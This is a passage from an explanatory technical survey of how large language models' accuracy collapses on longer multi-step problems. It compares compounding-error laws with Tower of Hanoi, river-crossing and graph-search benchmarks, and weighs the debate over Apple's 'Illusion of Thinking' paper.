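Another reply keeps the all-or-nothing score but measures it more finely. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let a model answer the same question up to 100,000 times, until it got it right. Small models that normally score zero succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and this rate rose steadily with model size. Hu and colleagues used the smaller models' results to predict a 2.4-billion-parameter model's success rate at writing code to within 0.05 percent. On some tasks, though, success grew faster than the formula for multi-step answers allows. They concluded that compounding mistakes could not explain those cases, and suggested that several mechanisms inside the network might be developing at once.

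The strongest evidence that some jumps are real comes from training the same model many times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small transformers on addition with numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models split into those that could handle the longer sums and those that could not, with few in between. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. Most studies train only one model at each size, so they could show a sudden jump or a fairly steady rise, depending on the seeds.

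To check whether exact match had created the split, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. The two groups remained. They also reset the last layers of a half-billion-parameter language model from Alibaba 80 times, retraining it each time on a mixture of news and exam questions, and found the same pattern. One group of models learned to give an answer in the required format, and the other never did. These results challenge both sides, because an individual model either has the ability or lacks it, but there need not be a critical size at which models acquire it.

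Averages can also hide changes in performance. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty and found that, over a range of model sizes, performance improved on hard questions and declined on easy ones. The two trends cancelled out, so average performance looked flat until both turned upwards. Some jumps are also more predictable than the original definition implied. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports predicting the point at which an ability appears. The predictions used models trained with about a quarter of the computation for two benchmarks and about half for two others.

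*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps. Researchers have since seen sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and inside networks during training. So a jump in accuracy alone is not evidence of a sudden change in the model, and researchers who suspect one have to check a finer measure.

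### From larger models to longer problems

On an accuracy curve, the length of the solution, which was a constant in Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, becomes the horizontal axis. Their formula then turns into the law for independent mistakes, in which a model with an error rate of *e* per step gets all *n* steps right with probability

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, used this law to explain failures on multiplication, a number puzzle and zebra puzzles. The accuracy of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 fell from near perfect to zero as problems got larger. GPT-4 got only 59 percent of products of two three-digit numbers right.

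They also allowed for lucky recoveries. Suppose that a model whose working is already wrong gets back to the correct value at the next step with probability of at most *c*. If *s* is the chance of being right after *n* − 1 steps, the chance after *n* steps is at most

(1 − *e*)*s* + *c*(1 − *s*).

As *n* grows, this bound falls exponentially towards *c*/(*c* + *e*) instead of zero. With an error rate of 1 percent and a recovery rate of 0.1 percent, it levels off at about 9 percent.

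Luck matters more in deduction problems, because there are only three possible answers (true, false or uncertain). If a model guesses whenever its working has gone wrong, its accuracy is (1 − *e*)^*n* + *g*(1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*), which falls towards the chance level *g*. Correcting this for chance gives exactly (1 − *e*)^*n*, so the law also applies to the chance-corrected score on these problems.

If the law holds, the scoring alone creates the collapse. A model with a per-step error rate of 0.1 percent gets 99.9 percent of its steps right whether the problem takes ten steps or ten thousand, so a plot of the share of correct steps against problem length is a horizontal line.

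Dziri and colleagues drew a different lesson from the same mathematics, treating compounding errors as a real limit on what transformers can do. In practical terms they have a point, because someone who needs the product of two numbers can't use an answer that is 90 percent correct. Hu and colleagues object to smoother metrics for much the same reason. The word "artefact" fits the inference from a steep curve to a sudden change inside the model, but the model's wrong answers are still wrong.

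But some of Dziri and colleagues' own results do not fit the law. They trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, and it was almost perfect on sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. A constant error rate cannot produce a boundary at the edge of the training data. They attribute the boundary to pattern matching, since the model more often got an answer right when it had seen the same pieces of working in training. They also found that correct answers do not always need correct steps, since 82 percent of the right answers in one set of multiplications contained at least one mistake in the working.

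### A decline without a plateau

The law makes a definite prediction about the shape of the curve. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps at which success falls to a given level *s*:

*n* = ln *s* / ln(1 − *e*).

At an error rate of 1 percent per step, success falls below one half at 69 steps. The width ratio, which is the number of steps at 10 percent success divided by the number at 90 percent, is always about 21.9 because the error rate cancels in the division.

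The curve also has no initial plateau. Accuracy falls most with the first step and by less with each step after that. A constant rate of independent mistakes therefore cannot produce a curve that stays level for many steps and then drops.

LoCM is a square root, so the width ratio on its scale is √21.9, or about 4.7, if every unit under the root carries the same risk of a mistake. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fell from 97 to 41 percent across the nine levels. After the correction for chance, the law predicts a fall of that size if LoCM rises about sevenfold. The problems in Zhang and colleagues' length control ranged in LoCM from 1.4 to 9.7, also about sevenfold. The comparison is rough because the averages of the lowest and highest levels must lie closer together than the extremes, and the real curve may be somewhat steeper than the law predicts. But independent mistakes could account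 for much of the decline without a critical interval.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same law to software tasks, measuring their length by the time a human would need instead of the number of steps. The law predicts that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks about 0.32 times as long as those on which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise, but later changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

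A ratio of 0.25 means that the decline is more gradual than the law predicts. Ord had pointed out in a footnote that this could happen if some tasks are riskier per minute than others. The risky tasks would fail early and the safe ones would hold up the average on long tasks, so the combined curve would fall more slowly even if every task had a constant error rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a large family of gradual curves can arise this way, so a gradual decline cannot establish whether errors become rarer within a task.

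Mixing problems with different error rates always makes the drop wider. If each problem has its own constant error rate, and the mix of rates is the same at every length, the width ratio is at least 21.9. A lower ratio therefore counts against the law, even if some problems have much higher error rates than others.

The effect of dependence between mistakes is harder to assess. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats the law as an upper bound on success, on the grounds that one mistake makes the next more likely. But under an all-or-nothing score, the first mistake ruins the answer, so later ones make no difference. If *e* is the average error rate over all steps, clustering the mistakes raises the success rate. With 100 steps and an average of one mistake per attempt, 37 percent of attempts would have no mistakes if mistakes were independent. If the same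 number of mistakes came in groups of five, 80 percent would have none. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) rightly calls the law only a baseline, which dependence can push results above or below.

Measured success rates can be higher or lower than independent failures at a constant rate would predict. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) reports 73 percent success on chains of 20 tasks, where independent failures would give 35 percent, though part of the gap comes from how it grades the chains. Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, found that accuracy per step drops as a task goes on.

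### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi shows how the same law can look like a sudden collapse. The solver must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the solver moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

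Suppose a model gets each move right with a probability of 99.9 percent, independently of the others:

| Disks | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 7 | 31 | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 | 2,047 | 4,095 |
| Complete solutions | 99% | 97% | 88% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% | 2% |

This curve is the same gentle decline as before when plotted against moves, but when plotted against disks it has a plateau, a steep drop and a floor near zero. That makes it look as if the model can solve the puzzle up to seven or eight disks and then loses the ability. The shape changes because counting disks is almost the same as taking the logarithm of the number of moves, and an exponential decline is S-shaped on a logarithmic scale. Ord makes the same observation about graphs of AI agents' success, which usually have a logarithmic time axis.

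Accuracy falls from 90 to 10 percent when the number of moves grows 21.9 times, which is about 4.5 doublings and so about 4.5 more disks. This holds for any small error rate. A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes has the same drop, only 3.3 disks later. Someone who expected a tenfold improvement to let the model solve much taller towers could easily conclude that it had reached a hard limit.

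When complexity is measured in disks, the drop becomes sharper relative to its location as models improve. The width ratio is about 1.7 at one mistake per thousand moves and about 1.3 at one per million. It tends to 1, as it would for a sharp threshold, although the models differ only in their constant error rate per move. Taking the logarithm of a complexity scale can have this effect, but taking the square root cannot. A claim that a drop sharpens therefore needs evidence that it also sharpens when complexity is measured in steps.

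The calculation also makes the scoring explanation testable. If a model's success on the Tower of Hanoi falls from 90 to 10 percent in clearly fewer than 4.5 disks, its mistakes do not occur independently at a constant rate, and mixing easier and harder attempts cannot explain the steeper fall. The error rate per move would have to be higher in larger puzzles or later in a solution. That would still not require a phase transition. If the error rate doubled with each extra disk, the expected number of mistakes would quadruple, and the same fall would take only about 2.2 disks.

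## Puzzle collapses and the objection that the test design caused them

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which they gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles in increasing sizes. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain size, and they took this as a sign of fundamental limits in how the models reason. Critics replied within the month that faults in the tests had caused the collapse.

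### Four puzzles that grow

The group wanted problems whose difficulty they could set exactly and whose answers a program could check move by move. Each puzzle keeps the same rules while one number, its size, increases.

Checker Jumping starts with a row of red checkers, a gap and an equal number of blue checkers, and the solver must swap the two colours. Checkers move only forward, either sliding into the gap or jumping over one checker of the other colour to reach it. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds two people for two or three actor-agent pairs and three people for more. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern by moving one top block at a time.

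| Puzzle | Size *n* | Fewest moves | Size at which the group reports a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 or 9 (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | checkers of each colour | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | 4 (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | actor and agent pairs | grows roughly in line with *n* | 3 (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | blocks | grows roughly in line with *n* | 30 |

The main comparisons paired a reasoning model with a standard model built on the same base: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The group also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings and a smaller model derived from R1. It analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per answer. An answer counted as correct if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, even if a shorter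 solution existed.

Shojaee and colleagues describe three regimes. On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both scored zero, so the long chain of thought only delayed the collapse. In its chains of thought, Claude often found a correct solution to easy puzzles early and then explored wrong ones. It found correct solutions to medium puzzles late, and never found any for hard puzzles.

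Most surprisingly, the chains of thought grew longer with puzzle size until accuracy was close to collapsing, then got shorter, although most were far below the token limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weakest in Claude.

The number of moves does not determine where a model fails. The models solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that take about 100 moves, but mostly failed River Crossing puzzles that take 11. The researchers suggest that the models saw few large River Crossing puzzles in training because these are rare on the web. For that reason, they compare sizes only within the same type of puzzle.

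### The Hanoi drop against independent mistakes

If mistakes are independent and equally likely at every move, success on the Tower of Hanoi takes about 4.5 extra disks to fall from 90 to 10 percent. The paper shows most of its accuracies only as plotted curves, but it does give one useful figure. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of the eight-disk puzzles, and its accuracy collapsed at nine disks. (A score out of 25 would be a multiple of 4 percent. The group discarded answers in the wrong format, so this may be 4 out of 22.)

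A success rate of 18.2 percent over 255 moves implies an error rate of about 0.67 percent per move. The law then predicts:

| Disks | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% | 18% | 3% | 0.1% |

At nine disks, a model with a true success rate of 3 percent would score zero out of 25 more than 40 percent of the time. R1's drop from 18 percent to zero with one extra disk is therefore consistent with independent mistakes, although it looks abrupt. The smaller puzzles are a better test of the law, because a model that solves nearly all the five-disk puzzles does better than the 81 percent the law predicts in the table.

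Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of the five-disk puzzles. Suppose its success rate there was 96 percent, or 24 out of 25. If every move had the same independent chance of error, its success rate at eight disks would be 71 percent. Even a rate of 90 percent at five disks would give 42 percent at eight. But Shojaee and colleagues describe a "complete accuracy collapse" from eight disks on. If that is accurate, Claude's success rate fell from about 90 percent to about zero within three disks, which is too steep a drop for a constant error rate to explain. That description may not be accurate, though, because they write elsewhere that models only begin to fail at eight disks.

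The position of the first wrong move supports the same conclusion. In eight-disk puzzles, it typically came around move 40 or 50. If the risk of error were the same at every move in every puzzle, a model that typically made its first mistake at move 50 would fail about a third of the five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves. Claude hardly ever failed them, so its error rate per move must have been higher in the eight-disk puzzles.

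Claude's first mistake came at around move 100 with ten disks, later than with eight, but before move 50 with twelve. Neither a fixed limit on the number of moves a model can track nor an error rate that rises with each added disk would produce this pattern.

### Whether the models ran out of room

Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse came mainly from the experiments' design. (Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) One objection is that the solutions were too long to write down. A move takes about 10 tokens, so a complete list for *n* disks takes about 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens.

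An earlier version of the paper assumed that models had to write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would use up 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to where accuracy drops. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. In the corrected version, models reach the limit at 12 or 13 disks, and an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse happens well before the limit and suggests instead that models cut their answers short because they misjudge how much room they have. In one replication, a model broke off its list of moves "to avoid making this too long".

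Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models make wrong moves long before space becomes a problem. With ten disks, the first mistake typically comes about a tenth of the way through the solution. This answers the objection well, because a model that understood the pattern but stopped early would leave a list with no wrong moves. *BeyondBench* (2025), another test of reasoning, describes how Qwen3-4B, a small model, made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk puzzle and then an illegal one. It continued with invalid moves and reported that it had finished at move 63, which is the length of a six-disk solution, although the seven-disk puzzle takes 127 moves.

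Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. No answer had to be long, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Ten attempts at each size were enough to show that the token limit was not the main cause. The experiment does not test whether compounding mistakes caused the failures, because every stage still had to be right.

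They also had two copies of the model take turns, but this worked less well, and the pair began to struggle at four disks. Their moves were mostly legal, but they kept looping and wrote at length without reaching a solution. A model can therefore fail on these puzzles without its answers getting shorter, which makes it less likely that giving up early is the underlying cause of the failures.

### River crossings that nobody can solve

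Lawsen also noticed that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues state that a puzzle with *N* pairs and a boat for *k* people has a solution if *k* is at least 4 or if *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. A boat for three therefore allows at most five pairs. The Apple group had tested six or more pairs with the same boat and marked every answer as a failure.

Testing puzzle sizes that have no solution was a plain mistake, and the group dropped them. In their appendix, they explain that the puzzle changes at six pairs, where the best boat size becomes four, but they do not mention that the dropped sizes were unsolvable. They argue that the main finding stands because most models had already failed the three-pair puzzle, which is solvable.

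That is true of the models they tested, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with any of the solvable puzzles that use a boat for two, including the one with three pairs. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take nearly 200 crossings. These require no search, because the solver can keep sending two pairs across and bringing one pair back, which never separates anyone from their agent. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, and five is the most pairs that can get across with a boat that size. Difficulty on this puzzle therefore does not simply increase with the number of pairs, and a curve that plots accuracy against that number mixes easy and hard puzzles.

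The river-crossing failures of the Apple group's models also look different from those on the Tower of Hanoi. In one chain of thought that the group printed, Claude works on a puzzle with only two pairs. It rejects legal crossings as violations of the rule about agents, then accepts one that breaks the rule. The prompt's example of the answer format is a correct solution to this same puzzle. The model had trouble applying the rule itself, so long sequences and accumulated slips do not explain this failure.

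### Partial credit and permission to write a program

The Apple group gave no credit for a solution with even one wrong move. Lawsen calculates that a model with 99.9 percent accuracy per token would get every token right in a 10,000-token answer, about the length of a ten-disk solution, less than 0.005 percent of the time. He does not fully endorse the calculation, since it assumes that models cannot adapt to their limits.

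Shojaee and colleagues answered with an experiment on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable token. If random token choices during a long answer caused the collapse, this setting should have helped. Instead, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse on the Tower of Hanoi, collapsing at 8 disks rather than 9. In Blocks World, it collapsed at 4 blocks rather than 30.

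The experiment rules out random sampling as the main cause, but not compounding mistakes. A model's most probable token can be wrong, and a chance of such an error at every move affects a long answer the same way whether or not the model picks tokens at random. To test compounding, the group would have needed to measure the share of correct moves or compare the shape of the curve with the law.

Lawsen then changed the question, asking several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy with answers of less than 5,000 tokens, though he did not have the budget for many trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are well known and probably appear in the training data. They compare this to a student asking to use software in a calculus exam, when the teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether the student can work it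 out.

Both sides have a point, but the result is weak evidence about the cause of the collapse. The same program solves 3 disks or 15, so the answer does not get longer as the puzzle grows. A model could write it correctly every time whether its accuracy on move lists falls because of a phase transition, independent slips or something else. The test does show that models can write the recursive rule that they fail to carry out move by move.

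Similarly, when the Apple group put step-by-step pseudocode for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. Critics suggested that the models already knew this famous method, so the group repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping and again saw no improvement. The second result is weaker evidence that models fail at carrying out known steps. The Hanoi pseudocode reduces the task to such steps, but the Checker Jumping pseudocode involves trying every possible move and backing up from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search for the solution.

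Shojaee and colleagues kept their central claim of a "complete accuracy collapse" in the version they presented at NeurIPS 2025. They added an appendix of replies to critics and a comparison between two more models, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, and removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. These changes do not affect the Hanoi collapse at eight or nine disks, which remains the best evidence in the paper.

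### Finding a path through a graph

In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a test that avoids most of these objections. They worried that the Apple puzzles take exponentially many moves and are easy to solve with a program. In their test, DeepRD, the solver has to find a path through a graph, a set of numbered points connected by one-way links. A path always exists, and the work grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

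Their example has five links: 2→3, 4→1, 3→6, 5→4 and 5→3. The solver must get from 5 to 6. 5 links to 4 and 3. Neither is the goal, so after one round of searching the solver cannot yet tell which way to go. A second round shows that 4 leads only to 1, while 3 leads to 6, so the path is 5→3→6.

The number of branches is the number of links out of the starting point, here 2. The lookahead is the number of rounds of search the solver needs to be sure of the first step, which is also 2. Lookahead can be much smaller than the length of the path. In a chain, where each point leads only to the next, the first step is obvious, so the lookahead is 1 however far away the goal is.

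The same graph can also be written as a deduction problem. Each point becomes an invented property, and each link becomes a rule such as "If someone is imuack then they are detmi." Given that Fae is inesam, the model must name the next step in a proof that Fae is detmi. The invented words keep the model from relying on what it knows about the world.

DeepRD contains 2,220 problems. The lookahead ranges from 2 to 800, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches and ten examples of each combination. The dataset also includes chains of 2 to 1,536 points. Rameshkumar and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and two standard models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. They also tested OpenAI's full o3 model on a few settings. R1 had scored 96 percent and o3-mini 99 percent on the hard part of an older graph test, but the average lookahead there was below 2, so those scores were weak evidence about longer searches.

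On DeepRD, every model's accuracy fell to zero. The reasoning models stayed accurate at longer lookaheads than the standard ones, but their accuracy dropped at a lookahead of around 100 to 200, and earlier when there were more branches. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, o3 found 10 percent of the paths with two branches and none with more. In the deduction version, R1 and o3 started to fail at lookaheads between 10 and 64. Their accuracy levelled off at about one half with two branches and one quarter with four, the rates expected from guessing.

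The token limit does not explain these results for the reasoning models. Rameshkumar and colleagues checked why each answer ended and found that R1 and o3-mini rarely reached the limit. These models' answers also got shorter at high lookahead, as in the Apple experiment. The two standard models reached the limit, so their curves are harder to interpret.

The models failed on long enough chains, even though a chain requires no choice between branches and the solver only has to look up each link in turn. They still did much better on chains than on graphs with two branches, and all of them were almost perfect when the prompt listed the links in the order of the path. So they can write out a long path, but they have trouble finding each link in a long, shuffled list. The group see this as a limit on reasoning. It could equally be a limit on looking things up in a long text, which a model might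 have even if its logic were flawless.

### What ten examples per point can establish

If a model solves none of ten problems, its true success rate at that setting could still be as high as 26 percent (at the usual 95 percent confidence level). If it solves all ten, the rate could be as low as 74 percent. Two neighbouring points on the curve can therefore show a drop from 100 percent to zero when the real change is much smaller.

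Pooled together, five consecutive settings without a success give zero out of 50, which puts the average success rate below about 6 percent. So there is little doubt that accuracy ends up near zero at high lookahead. The shape of the fall is much less certain, and Rameshkumar and colleagues call it abrupt without measuring its width.

Independent mistakes could produce a similar pattern. Suppose the number of links a model has to look up grows in proportion to the lookahead, and the model succeeds 90 percent of the time at a lookahead of 10. If its mistakes are independent, its expected accuracy is 35 percent at 100 and 12 percent at 200. With ten examples at each lookahead, a typical result would be nine successes, then three or four, then one. On an axis that runs to 800, this would look like a steep early drop followed by a long stretch near zero. Ruling out independent mistakes would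 require showing that accuracy stays high until shortly before it falls, with enough problems at each point to be sure.

Rameshkumar and colleagues examined 20 cases in which R1 had wrongly concluded that no path existed. In 15, R1 overlooked a link that was in the list at some step. In five, it missed one of the links out of the starting point and so ignored a whole branch. After such a slip, the rest of the working was usually consistent but followed the wrong route. Rameshkumar and colleagues compare this to the errors that Dziri and colleagues found in multiplication, where one early mistake makes everything after it wrong.

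This fits the idea that small mistakes add up to complete failure, but the paper does not test whether the mistakes are independent or measure how often they occur at each size. The error rate per link may well rise, because larger problems come with longer lists. A graph with eight branches and a lookahead of 100 has at least 800 links to search through. A rising error rate would make the drop steeper than the law predicts. This test does not separate the effects of prompt length and search depth, because both increase together. The chains do not separate them either, since a longer chain also means a longer list.

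The collapse is less alarming in practice than the curves make it look. The group found that a lookahead of 100 is at the 99th percentile in a large graph of facts from Wikidata, so most questions would fall within the range the models handle. Mathematical proofs come closer to the limit. In one collection, half the proofs have more than about 16 lines, and a quarter have more than about 32. This is roughly the range in which the models failed at the deduction version, although a line of a proof is only roughly equivalent to a round of search.

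### Abrupt failure as a sign of pattern matching

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* starts from the hypothesis that a model's accuracy should decline gradually as problems get harder if it really reasons, but drop abruptly if it matches patterns from its training data. The study tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine families of puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, sudoku, Rubik's Cube and the satisfiability of logical formulas. The average success rate fell most steeply between the third and fourth levels of difficulty, and the study concludes that the models rely on brittle heuristics.

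The hypothesis does not hold up well under the study's own mathematics. For the Tower of Hanoi, the study treats mistakes as independent and notes that this leads to a sharp collapse in accuracy. But the accuracy of a solver that reasons at every step, following the correct algorithm with an occasional slip, would also plunge as a few disks are added.

A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display is an even simpler counterexample. It uses a proper algorithm throughout, but fails on any sum above 99,999,999. Pattern matching can also fail gradually. A program that had memorised the answers to 90 percent of the small puzzles, 60 percent of the medium ones and 20 percent of the large ones would show a fairly smooth decline without any reasoning. So neither a sudden collapse nor a gradual decline reliably indicates whether a system is reasoning or matching patterns.

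The study defines the threshold as the complexity at which accuracy falls fastest, but any falling curve has such a point, even a smooth one. For example, if a solver makes one mistake per thousand Hanoi moves, its accuracy falls fastest at about ten disks. The puzzles also come in only five or six levels of difficulty, which the researchers matched across tasks by judgement, so a large drop from one level to the next may just mean that the next level is much harder. The study lists the coarse levels among its limitations, but it does not report how many attempts each result is based on.

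Its comparison between puzzles is better evidence that models rely on familiar patterns. GPT-5 Pro solved satisfiability problems up to the sixth level but failed the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth, where Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve Rubik's Cube at the sixth level, yet it failed early on several other puzzles. If the results reflected a single general ability to reason, the models would presumably rank more consistently across puzzles. But people are also better at some puzzles than others, and a model that had learned a sound method for one puzzle and none for another would produce the same uneven results.

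## The claim that errors grow smoothly but faster than independent mistakes would

Claude's accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi fell too steeply for a constant error rate per move, but a steeper fall need not be a phase transition. Some researchers accept that models stay almost perfect up to a certain length and then fail quickly, and they think this behaviour is real however the answers are scored. But they describe the whole accuracy curve with a smooth formula that has only two adjustable parameters and no critical point.

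### One simple step, repeated

Hou and colleagues used three tasks that repeat one simple operation *N* times. In the first, the model replaces every letter of a string with the next one in a short alphabet, so that ADBAA becomes BACBB if the alphabet ends at D. In the second, it adds two numbers of *N* digits. In the third, which comes from quantum mechanics, it multiplies two strings of the symbols I, X, Y and Z, position by position, using a small multiplication table. It also keeps track of an overall factor (1, −1, i or −i), which each position can change.

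They tested five models without access to tools such as code. Each model usually got 100 problems at each length, ten to a prompt, and an answer counted as correct only if every symbol was right. The half-length, the *N* at which accuracy passes 50 percent, is a convenient summary of each curve.

| Model | Half-length, letters (alphabet of 13) | Half-length, addition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 79 |
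| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16 | 244 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 344 |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 73 |
| GPT-5 | 167 | not tested |

A step in one task is not equivalent to a step in another. Claude gets half its sums right at 244 digits, but it gets half its letter-shifting problems right at only 16 letters. Grok 4 does better than Claude on letters and much worse on sums. All these lengths are tiny compared with the amount of text the models can take in, so lack of room does not explain the failures.

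### A formula for a rising error rate

With a constant error rate *b*, accuracy is close to e^(−*bN*). Hou and colleagues let the rate grow with the length of the problem, multiplying it by a factor *a* for each added step:

accuracy = exp(−*b N a*^(*N*−1)).

If *a* is 1, the formula reduces to the law for independent mistakes. A slightly larger *a* changes the curve a lot. With *b* = 0.005 and *a* = 1.02, accuracy is 94 percent at 10 steps, 52 percent at 50 and 3 percent at 100. With the same *b* and *a* = 1, it would still be 61 percent at 100 steps. The fitted values of *a* range from 1.003 to 1.10.

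Hou and colleagues also give a formula for the length at which the "accuracy cliff" occurs:

*N*\* ≈ 1 + ln(1/*b*) / ln *a*.

This is the length at which the error rate per step would reach one, and it lies far beyond the actual drop in accuracy. In the example it is 269 steps, but accuracy falls past 50 percent at 51. The cliff lengths they report for real models are half-lengths, which do not have this problem.

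They fitted the formula to 19 curves, one for each combination of model and task, and compared it with a constant error rate and with three other smooth laws. Their measure of fit penalises extra parameters, and a difference of 10 points is usually considered decisive. The constant error rate lost on all 19 curves, by between 35 and about 1,600 points. The four laws that allow a steeper drop fitted about equally well:

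| Law | Accuracy | Curves on which it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially rising error rate | exp(−*b N a*^(*N*−1)) | 3 |
| Quadratic | exp(−*uN* − *vN*²) | 0 |
| Stretched exponential | exp(−(*N*/*N*₀)^*γ*) | 14 |
| Logistic | 1 / (1 + e^((*N*−*N*₀)/*w*)) | 2 |

The data therefore show where accuracy drops and roughly how steeply, but not which formula is right. The half-lengths from the four laws differ by no more than 15 percent. Hou and colleagues measure steepness by dividing the distance between the lengths at which accuracy is 80 and 20 percent by the half-length. A constant error rate always gives 2, and smaller values mean a steeper drop. Their curves give between 0.61 and 1.55, which corresponds to width ratios of about 3 to 14 in their formula, compared with 21.9 for a constant rate. So every curve is steeper than independent mistakes would produce, though some only moderately.

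Hou and colleagues' result rules out an error rate that is the same at every length. It does not establish their inference that mistakes at different steps are not independent. Suppose each letter has a 1 percent chance of being wrong in a 20-letter string and a 3 percent chance in a 40-letter string. The curve would be too steep for a constant rate even if the mistakes within each string were completely independent. Each prompt also contained ten problems, so making every problem one letter longer added ten letters to the reply, which may also have raised the error rate.

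### Mistakes that influence one another

To explain the curves, Hou and colleagues borrow the physicist's model of a magnet. Each position in the answer is a spin, *s*ᵢ, which is +1 if the position is right and −1 if it is wrong. An outside field of strength *h* pushes every spin towards +1. Every pair of spins also has a random coupling, *J*ᵢⱼ, which favours either agreement or disagreement. The energy of a pattern of right and wrong positions is

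*E* = −Σ *J*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ − *h* Σ *s*ᵢ,

and patterns with lower energy are more probable. Without couplings, each position is right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2*h*)), independently of the rest. Weak couplings with typical strength *J* add a second term to the logarithm of the accuracy:

ln(accuracy) ≈ −*N* ln(1 + e^(−2*h*)) − (*J*²/4) *N*(*N* − 1)(1 − tanh⁴*h*).

The first term grows in proportion to the length, as with independent mistakes. The second grows with the square of the length, as the number of pairs does, so it eventually dominates. For up to 19 positions, Hou and colleagues could calculate the accuracy exactly by going through every pattern. With *h* = 2.5 and *J* = 0.5, the half-length was 8.5 positions, compared with 103 without couplings.

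Hou and colleagues call this model a phenomenological description and regard the real mechanism as unknown. Its couplings work in both directions, whereas a language model's later tokens cannot affect its earlier ones. More importantly, the drop depends on their assumption that each coupling keeps the same strength as the number of spins grows. In the standard version of such a magnet, the couplings get weaker, and they report no drop under that assumption. The model also produces only steep drops, so it cannot match the gentler curves among the 19.

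### Small errors that cross a threshold

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, start from the attention mechanism instead. To add two long numbers, a model needs only two digits and a carry at each step, and should ignore everything else. But its attention is not perfectly tuned, so every irrelevant digit slightly affects the result, and the combined error grows with the number of digits. While this error is small, the model still outputs the right digit because it picks the token nearest to its internal result, much as rounding removes a small inaccuracy. Once the error passes a threshold, a different token is nearer and the model makes a mistake.

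To turn this into a formula, they treat the error as a vector with *q* components, one for each direction in which the model could plausibly go wrong. Each component follows a bell curve whose spread grows with the length of the task, *c*, as *σc*^*α*. An answer is fully correct if the largest error while the model writes it stays below the threshold *τ*. The probability of this is

accuracy = *γ*(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*^(2*α*))) / Γ(*q*/2), with *r* = *qσ*²/*τ*².

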